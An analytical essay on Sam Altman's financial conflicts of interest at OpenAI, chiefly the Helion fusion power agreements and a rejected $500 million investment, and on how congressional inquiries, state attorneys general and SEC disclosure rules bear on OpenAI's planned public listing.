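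She complained that the discussions lacked "candor" and "substance". This is harder to check, but it is a reasonable concern even when everyone follows the voting rules, because directors who know that the chief executive owns part of a supplier still need someone to tell them whether its product works.

Altman confirmed that OpenAI reached an agreement with Helion in 2024. He called it "a way for us to have the opportunity" to buy power in the future, and Brockman described it as a non-binding roadmap. 新智元 presents Zilis's remarks as criticism of the 2024 agreement, but she had left the board by then. She may have been remembering an earlier stage of the same negotiation.

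A second agreement followed in March 2026. It gives OpenAI the right to buy up to 50 gigawatts from Helion by 2035, according to Business Today. Altman testified that he knew of the agreement but not its details. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) had reported during the talks that OpenAI might initially get 12.5% of Helion's output, and the equivalent of 5 gigawatts by 2030. Many conditions remained, including the choice of a site.

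These quantities are enormous for a company that has never sold any electricity. Five gigawatts is the output of 100 plants the size of Orion, and 50 gigawatts would take 1,000. If the 5 gigawatts were 12.5% of Helion's output, Helion would need 800 such plants by 2030, about when it expects Orion to reach full power. It is hard to believe that anyone at OpenAI was counting on the 2030 figure. By May 2026, OpenAI had not bought or received any power from Helion.

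### The $500 million proposal

In January 2025 Helion raised $425 million at a valuation of $5.4 billion. Altman, an existing investor, took part, and a fund run by the Japanese group SoftBank joined as a new investor (Helion, 2025). Altman had asked SoftBank to back Helion while SoftBank was finalising a $40 billion investment in OpenAI, according to Business Today, citing an April 2026 Wall Street Journal report. SoftBank's chief executive, Masayoshi Son, handled the Helion deal personally, which surprised some of his staff.

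The request created a conflict, although a policy that covered only OpenAI's own contracts would not have applied to it, because OpenAI was not buying anything from Helion. SoftBank might have agreed in order to please Altman, who was negotiating with it, and he might then have felt that he owed SoftBank a favour in the OpenAI talks. There is no public evidence that SoftBank got better terms from OpenAI as a result.

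Helion later fell behind on its technical promises and began to run low on cash. Altman proposed that OpenAI put about $500 million into a new funding round, which Helion expected to reach $1 billion. At the proposed price, Helion would have been worth about $35 billion, up from $5.4 billion in January 2025.

Employees who reviewed the proposal doubted that Helion's technology was viable. Some avoided a Slack channel that OpenAI had set up to discuss the investment, worried that their comments "might wind up in court". The House Oversight Committee quoted that phrase from the Journal's report in a letter to Altman.

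OpenAI decided not to invest. 新智元 attributes this to strong internal protest, but Business Today describes only doubts and unease. The decision may have had little to do with Altman's stake, since OpenAI's executives were also pressing staff to concentrate on its main products that spring, and an investment in a fusion company would have been easy to drop.

Without OpenAI, Helion reduced its target to $250 million at a valuation of $15 billion. But in June it raised $465 million at a valuation of $15.5 billion, in a round led by the investment firm Thrive Capital. Helion did not name OpenAI among the investors. Another $35 million in September brought the total to $500 million, according to *Helion funding round grows to $500M* (Stiffler, 2026).

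### What the deal could have done for Altman's shares

OpenAI's $500 million would have bought only about 1.4% of Helion, but the price would have set the paper value of all the other shares, including Altman's one-third stake.

The table assumes that Altman owned exactly a third and that all shares were worth the same. It ignores taxes, debts and dilution, which is the fall in existing owners' percentages when a company issues new shares.

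| Helion's valuation | Altman's one-third stake | Shares OpenAI would have bought for $500 million |
|---|---|---|
| $5.4 billion (January 2025) | $1.8 billion | $77 million |
| $15.5 billion (June 2026) | $5.2 billion | $221 million |
| $35 billion (the proposal) | $11.7 billion | $500 million |

The proposal would therefore have added about $9.9 billion to the paper value of Altman's stake, or nearly $20 for every dollar OpenAI invested. The gain falls to around $9 billion after allowing for dilution from a $1 billion round and a stake slightly under a third. That is still more than twice Forbes's estimate of his fortune in May 2026.

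Most of this gain would have been unrealized, but it might have let him borrow more if his Helion shares were among those he had pledged to JPMorgan.

The June round suggests that $35 billion was too high. At the price Thrive and the others paid, shares that had cost OpenAI $500 million would have been worth $221 million, a paper loss of $279 million. This comparison is a little unfair to Altman, because OpenAI's money and endorsement would have made Helion more valuable. Thrive is also an investor in OpenAI, and Business Today describes it as closely associated with Altman. If these ties had any effect, they probably raised the price.

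Altman had much more to gain from the announcement of the Reddit deal than from any overpayment, but at Helion his conflict was over the price. OpenAI would have wanted to pay as little as possible for each share, while Altman stood to gain about $333 million on paper from every extra $1 billion in Helion's valuation.

### Who proposed it, who knew and who could refuse

The first difficulty in applying a conflict policy to Helion is that the person with the interest proposed the investment.

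Molo, Musk's lawyer, asked Altman what his recusal from OpenAI's dealings with Helion had meant in practice. Altman replied that it covered "the decision to proceed and the final approval of terms." By that definition, he could suggest the investment, argue for it and help set the price as long as he left before the vote, and the employees who assessed Helion would know what he wanted.

Altman also testified that he spends "a huge percentage" of his time at OpenAI securing energy and computing. Until March 2026 he did this while chairing an energy company. He could leave dealings with Helion to a colleague, but he would still help decide how much electricity OpenAI needed and how much risk it should take on unproven sources.

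Altman had spoken publicly about his Helion investment, and by Zilis's account the old board knew of it too. Outsiders did not know how large it was, and Axios wrote as late as March 2026 that he had not disclosed its size. The directors may well have had the figure, but to judge the $500 million proposal properly, they would also have needed to know about Brockman's shares, any loan secured on Altman's shares, and Altman's request to SoftBank.

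OpenAI has not disclosed who turned the investment down. It might have been the audit committee, which in October 2025 had approved the purchase of another company linked to Altman. That would be the best evidence so far that the committee can refuse him. Executives might instead have stopped the proposal before it reached any director. That would show that some of his subordinates were willing to oppose him, but not whether the committee can refuse him.

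The gaps in the Slack channel are a problem in either case, because the directors don't get frank technical advice when employees keep their doubts out of writing. The employees may have been prudent, since the Helion deals did come up in court, but a good policy would have given them a safe way to send their assessment straight to the directors.

### What changed when he left Helion's board

Altman announced on 23 March 2026 that he had left Helion's board because Helion and OpenAI were starting to explore working together "at significant scale". He kept his shares, according to Reuters' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman exits Helion Energy's board as firms explore partnership* (2026). A source told Axios that he had also recused himself from the deal discussions.

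Leaving Helion's board removed a real conflict, because Altman no longer owes the company a director's loyalty or votes on the price of its power or shares. He may still have considerable influence there because he owns a third of the company.

The timing of Altman's departure from Helion in 2026 is harder to defend. He was already Helion's chairman when it signed the 2024 agreement with OpenAI, and when OpenAI's old board discussed a power deal before that, so his reason for leaving applied both times. He could argue that a non-binding agreement was too small a matter to resign over, but that argument is weaker for the earlier proposal, which Zilis remembered as a plan for Helion to become a "massive power provider".

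His financial incentive did not change. To address that, the board could ask him to sell part of the stake, or to give away any increase in its value that followed a deal with OpenAI. The second option would let him keep an investment he has held for more than a decade.

### How good is the defence?

Altman's defenders can cite a fair amount of evidence. OpenAI needs huge amounts of electricity, and other technology companies have made similar bets on fusion. Microsoft signed with Helion in 2023, and Google has agreed to buy 200 megawatts from a competitor, Commonwealth Fusion Systems. Stenlund's *USA går in med miljarder i Sam Altmans kärnfusionsbolag* (2026) reports that the US government plans to invest $175 million in Helion. According to EconoTimes' *Helion Seeks Up to $175 Million in Federal Chip Funding* (2026), the award would support work on chips and power equipment in return for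 a minority stake, and was not yet final in late October. OpenAI has an option on cheap, clean power if Helion succeeds, and seems to have risked little if it fails.

The main weakness in this defence is that an option can cost OpenAI almost nothing and still be valuable to Helion. According to Business Today, Helion has cited its contract with OpenAI in conversations with prospective investors. A right to buy 50 gigawatts looks like demand from one of the world's best-known companies, even if OpenAI never uses it. Investors impressed by it may pay more for Helion's shares, and about a third of the increase goes to Altman.

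It is unclear how much the contract contributed to the June valuation. Investors were also weighing Polaris's results and the rush to find power for data centres, and some may have given the contract less weight because Altman ran OpenAI and owned so much of Helion. Still, OpenAI's directors should have treated the agreement as valuable to Helion and asked for something in return, such as a fixed low price for the power or a warrant like the one OpenAI got from Cerebras. Neither company has published the terms, so the directors may have done this.

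Altman can fairly be criticized for promoting a deal that could have added billions of dollars to his own wealth on paper, while regarding himself as recused because other people would make the final decision. On the public evidence, he did not hide his interest from the board, and OpenAI has not lost money on Helion. If OpenAI's policy allows a recused person to promote a deal, the board should change it so that recusal starts before anyone makes a proposal. Altman could still tell the directors that Helion was looking for money, but someone else would have to decide whether OpenAI was interested.

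## Congress, state attorneys general and securities rules

Most of what outsiders know about OpenAI's dealings with Helion came from newspaper reports and a lawsuit, because no rule required OpenAI to disclose them. In May 2026, during the Musk trial, a congressional committee and ten state attorneys general asked for more information about Altman's conflicts of interest. OpenAI would have to disclose more if it sold shares to the public, but federal rules would not require it to disclose some of the episodes that most worry its critics.

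### The House Oversight Committee's letter

James Comer, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the House Oversight Committee, wrote to Altman on 8 May. He explained that the committee was investigating whether investments of nonprofits' money "artificially inflate valuations" of startups, including those in which a nonprofit's own executives or directors have stakes. The results could lead to legislation. Comer made two requests, with a deadline of 22 May:

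- A briefing on how OpenAI identifies and prevents conflicts, from its chief legal officer, general counsel or another officer "with oversight of" the audit committee.
- All documents and communications since 2015 about the audit committee and about OpenAI's conflict policies for directors and officers, including the policies themselves.

The wording of the first request is a little odd, since an audit committee is supposed to oversee a company's officers, not the other way round.

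The House Oversight Committee's letter contains no new evidence about Altman and relies on a Reuters report about Brockman's testimony, the Wall Street Journal's April investigation and Altman's Forbes profile. Comer overstated one point when he wrote that the old board had asked Altman to step down because it knew so little about his investments. According to Business Today's summary of the Journal's reporting, some directors were uneasy about this, and Toner testified that the firing had no single cause.

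Comer's concern about donated money doesn't fit OpenAI very well either. The $500 million Altman wanted to put into Helion would presumably have come from the business, which raises most of its money from investors. But the nonprofit owns part of the business, so it would still have shared in any loss. With the 26% it held when the restructuring closed, it would bear about $26 million of every $100 million OpenAI overpaid.

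It is unclear whether OpenAI gave the briefing or handed over any documents, or what the committee has done since. The letter was a request, not a subpoena, so missing the deadline carried no penalty. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and the new committee would then have to decide whether to continue the inquiry.

Taylor gave the nearest thing to a public answer when he testified on 11 May, the day the committee posted the letter. He called Altman "forthright" and "proactive and transparent" about his ties to other companies, according to PYMNTS's *Sam Altman’s Investments Face Scrutiny From Oversight Committee*. The testimony is stronger evidence than his similar statement in 2024 because he was under oath, but he could still vouch only for what Altman had disclosed.

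### The attorneys general's letter

On 12 May, Montana's attorney general, Austin Knudsen, and nine other Republican attorneys general wrote to the SEC chair, Paul Atkins. The others were from Alabama, Arkansas, Florida, Idaho, Iowa, Louisiana, Nebraska, Oklahoma and West Virginia, according to *Attorney General McCuskey, coalition of AGs urge SEC to review OpenAI*, from the West Virginia Attorney General's Office. The Decoder's *Sam Altman's personal investments face political scrutiny ahead of OpenAI's planned IPO* mentions only six attorneys general, perhaps because the Journal reported on the letter before all ten had signed.

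The attorneys general accused Altman of "a history of self-dealing and serious conflicts of interest" and asked the SEC to examine OpenAI's filings more strictly than usual. They also argued that because Altman held no direct equity, his interests had "only limited alignment" with OpenAI's performance. The table compares the four disclosures they wanted from OpenAI, as listed by Columbia Gorge News, with what federal rules would normally require when a company goes public.

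| What the attorneys general asked for | What the rules would normally require |
|---|---|
| All Altman's investments in companies that do business with OpenAI, or might in the future | Only his interests in deals large enough to report |
| Every deal he sought for his own companies, and how the board approved or rejected it | Completed and currently proposed deals above the threshold, but usually not rejected ones |
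| Why the board removed him in November 2023, what it found about his candour, and what OpenAI has done about it | No specific requirement |
| How OpenAI will manage his conflicts after the share sale | A description of its policy for reviewing such deals |

The attorneys general were mainly concerned about pensions. Montana Public Radio's *Briefs* (2026) reported that Knudsen was worried about the state's funds for teachers, police officers and other public employees. Many pension funds own index funds, which automatically buy shares of large listed companies. The letter therefore called state pensions likely "forced buyers" of OpenAI, according to Bloomberg Law's *State Legal Leaders Seek SEC Probe of OpenAI’s Public Offering* (2026).

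Altman's conflicts would probably cost such funds little directly, even though they could not easily avoid owning OpenAI. Suppose a pension fund has $10 billion in an index and OpenAI makes up 1% of it, so the fund owns $100 million of OpenAI's shares. If OpenAI is worth $1 trillion and wastes $1 billion on one of Altman's companies, the fund loses about $100,000. A scandal that forced Altman out could cost it much more, which is a better reason for pension managers to want the information.

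The attorneys general also wrote that the SEC "must not permit that apparent misconduct to persist" after a share sale. The SEC has little power to prevent that when it reviews a filing. It can delay the sale until the company has disclosed enough, but it does not decide whether the company is a good investment or whether its chief executive should sell his other holdings.

The letter has had no known result. The SEC does not usually discuss filings under review, but it publishes its correspondence with a company at least 20 business days after the review ends. If OpenAI goes public, that correspondence should show whether the SEC asked about Altman's investments.

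In June, several states subpoenaed OpenAI in a separate investigation into user safety, according to ABC News' *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm as IPO looms* (2026).

### Where the share sale stands

A company can submit drafts of its S-1 confidentially and get the SEC's comments before making the document public. It must publish the document at least 15 days before it starts presenting the offer to investors, unless it withdraws the draft first, in which case it never has to publish it.

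OpenAI announced its confidential draft S-1 on 8 June 2026. "We expect it to leak so we're just announcing it," the company wrote in *Confidential submission of draft S-1 to the SEC* (2026). It had not chosen a date for the listing, and said that some of its plans would probably be easier to carry out as a private company. Ghaffary and Lipschultz (2026) reported in *ChatGPT maker OpenAI confidentially files for IPO, a week after Anthropic* that OpenAI was working with Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley on a listing that could come as early as the autumn.

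The planned listing date has since moved back. In August, chief financial officer Sarah Friar told staff that OpenAI would be public in 2027, or sooner if it kept growing fast. She said the $122 billion it had raised in March gave it flexibility, according to *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says* (Dina, 2026), which cited CNBC. In November, Brockman also said he expected OpenAI to be ready in 2027. The company was then seeking about $30 billion more from private investors, partly in case the listing slipped, according to *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027* (Kitson, 2026).

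On 4 December, Constantin (2026) noted in *OpenAI makes revenue its ‘north star’ ahead of its planned IPO* that OpenAI's sales growth had reportedly stalled. At the time, OpenAI still planned to list in 2027 and, as far as is known, its S-1 was still confidential.

### Which deals would OpenAI have to disclose?

The main federal rule on insiders' deals is Item 404 of Regulation S-K, the SEC's rules on what companies must disclose outside their financial accounts. OpenAI would have to describe any deal it took part in that involved more than $120,000 and in which a "related person" had a direct or indirect material interest.

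Related persons are directors, senior executives, shareholders with more than 5%, and their immediate families, including spouses and siblings. If OpenAI had made a deal with Stoke Space, the rocket company in which Altman's husband had invested, the husband's interest would have counted even if Altman had none of his own. In a deal with Lattice, his brother Jack's interest in that company would have counted too.

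For each such deal, OpenAI would have to name the person and give the approximate value of the deal and of that person's interest in it. An S-1 covers the last three full financial years and the current one. If OpenAI published its S-1 in 2027 with accounts for 2026, it would have to disclose such deals back to January 2024, including the Reddit agreement and both known Helion agreements.

Under SEC rules, an insider's interest in a deal is "material" if investors would consider the information significant, given the size of the deal, how important the interest is to the insider, and how the insiders are connected to the deal and to each other. The SEC does not set a dollar figure for materiality.

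Item 404 also excludes an insider's interest if it comes only from owning less than 10% of the other company, being one of its directors, or both. The 10% limit applies to the combined holdings of all OpenAI's related persons, so Altman's shares in a supplier would be added to Brockman's, the other directors' and Microsoft's. Microsoft's shares would count because it is a large shareholder in OpenAI.

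The table applies the rule to Altman's reported interests. OpenAI's lawyers have more information and could reach different conclusions.

| Deal | Altman's reported interest | Would OpenAI have to disclose it? |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit, data and advertising | 7.6% in May 2024 | Probably not, unless other related persons owned another 2.4% |
| Oklo, no known deal with OpenAI | No current figure | Not unless they make a deal, and perhaps not then |
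| Helion, power agreements of 2024 and 2026 | About a third | The 2026 agreement probably; the non-binding 2024 one is less certain |
| Helion, rejected $500 million investment | About a third | Probably not |
| Cerebras, computing | $3.2 million at the end of 2025 | Probably not because of his stake |
| Merge Labs, investment | Director, reportedly without equity | Perhaps not, if the board seat is his only tie |

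The Reddit result is strange because Altman's stake gained about $70 million on paper on the evening of the announcement. The exception depends on the percentage of the other company that the insider owns, not its dollar value. An executive with 9% of a $10 billion supplier has a $900 million stake and can still qualify. OpenAI disclosed Altman's Reddit shares in 2024 anyway, though the rule would not have required it.

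Altman's interest in Oklo could be even harder to see. If he owned 4%, Oklo would not have to name him now that he has left its board. If OpenAI then bought power from Oklo, his stake might not appear in either company's filings.

Helion is the clearest case for disclosure because Altman's stake is far above 10%. The 2026 agreement could be worth billions of dollars, although a right to buy power may be hard to value when OpenAI might never use it. But Item 404 covers only deals that a company makes or currently plans. It would not normally cover the $500 million investment that OpenAI turned down. It would also not cover Altman's request that SoftBank invest in Helion, because OpenAI was not a party to that deal. An S-1 that fully complied with Item 404 could therefore describe the power agreement and leave out these two episodes, which were arguably the most troubling.

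Other rules might fill part of this gap. A company's S-1 cannot leave out important facts if the omission would make the rest misleading, and OpenAI would probably have to warn investors about Altman's outside interests in general terms. The SEC could also ask for more detail. But disclosure requirements may weaken before OpenAI lists. *We got California to intervene about OpenAI’s corporate switch from nonprofit status* (Aguilar and Bracy, 2026) reports that the SEC has proposed less disclosure for higher-valued share sales. Aguilar and Bracy belong to EyesOnOpenAI, which has asked the SEC to make OpenAI disclose its governance risks in full.

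### The conflict policy would finally become clearer

Item 404 also requires a company to describe its policy for reviewing insiders' deals: which deals it covers, what standards apply, who applies them and whether the policy is in writing. The company must also identify any deal it reports that the policy did not require it to review, or for which it did not follow the policy. These disclosures would help answer questions OpenAI has left open since announcing a stronger policy in March 2024. They might still not reveal whether an executive with a conflict can take part in negotiations, because a company can describe its policy without publishing the full text.

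OpenAI's governance guidelines might not become public if it listed on Nasdaq, which, unlike the New York Stock Exchange, does not require companies to post them. Both exchanges require the audit committee or another independent group of directors to review related-party transactions, but those reviews are largely limited to deals that Item 404 covers. OpenAI would still need its own policy to cover a case like Reddit.

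The S-1 must also name the directors the company considers independent and identify the standard it used. For each of them, it must describe the types of other ties the board considered. These disclosures would address the campaigners' complaint that OpenAI had never explained how Taylor and D'Angelo qualify as independent.

D'Angelo may also have a financial tie to Cerebras, whose website lists him as an investor, along with Altman, Brockman and Sutskever, according to ArcaMax. EyesOnOpenAI told California's attorney general that these investments were "evidence of self-dealing". That goes too far, since owning shares in a supplier does not show that anyone influenced the purchase or hid the shares from the board. But if D'Angelo was one of the directors who approved the Cerebras deal, OpenAI's main safeguard against Altman's conflict of interest depended partly on someone with a similar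 conflict. OpenAI has not disclosed who approved the deal or whether D'Angelo took part.

### Could OpenAI avoid the rules on independent directors?

Both exchanges normally require a majority of independent directors and leave executives' pay and director nominations to them. They exempt "controlled companies", in which one person, group or company holds more than half the voting power for electing directors, from these requirements. Federal rules still require a fully independent audit committee, though a newly listed company has up to a year to comply.

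OpenAI could probably qualify as a controlled company. The nonprofit's ordinary shares are well short of a majority, but its special Class N shares give it almost complete control over who sits on the board. Aguilar and Bracy point out that the nonprofit could sell all its ordinary shares and keep this control.

The exemption would be of limited use, however, because OpenAI promised California that a majority of its directors would be independent and that three company committees would consist only of independent directors. OpenAI would still be bound by that promise even if an exchange waived these requirements, and the attorney general could sue to enforce it.

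As a controlled company, OpenAI could gain a looser definition of independence. The California memorandum leaves that judgement to the company's board, while the exchanges set specific limits. With the controlled-company exemption, OpenAI could keep Taylor or D'Angelo on its pay committee even if they failed the exchange's test. It would not need the exemption for the board as a whole, because even if Altman, Taylor and D'Angelo were all judged not independent, the other six of the nine directors could still form an independent majority.

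The audit committee matters most for Altman's conflicts, and the exemption does not cover it. Its members cannot accept consulting or advisory fees from the company. That might not exclude Taylor or D'Angelo, since as far as is known their businesses pay OpenAI, not the other way around. The federal rule also allows members to sit on the boards of both a company and its parent. OpenAI needs this because all nine of the company's directors also sit on the nonprofit's board.

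### Payments to investors are a different matter

OpenAI has not yet published its own figures for related-party transactions. The available figures come from press accounts of its confidential filing, which OpenAI can still revise. 新智元 reported that these transactions made up 45% of first-quarter spending, much of it payments to investors such as Microsoft. Chang put the "spending web" in the filing at $665 billion.

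Little of the $665 billion seems to be tied to Altman personally. The total is close to the roughly $600 billion that OpenAI told investors in February it planned to spend on AI infrastructure by 2030, so most of it may be for data centres and chips. The largest known deal with a company in which Altman has invested, the Cerebras agreement, is worth more than $20 billion, or about 3% of the total, and his stake in Cerebras is tiny.

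Deals with large investors have their own risks. For example, Microsoft could use its position as a shareholder to charge OpenAI more for computing. But Altman would not gain personally from that as he would from a contract with Helion, and directors without ties to Microsoft can negotiate with it as they would with any other supplier. Item 404 would distinguish the two kinds of deal by requiring OpenAI to identify the related person and that person's interest in each transaction.
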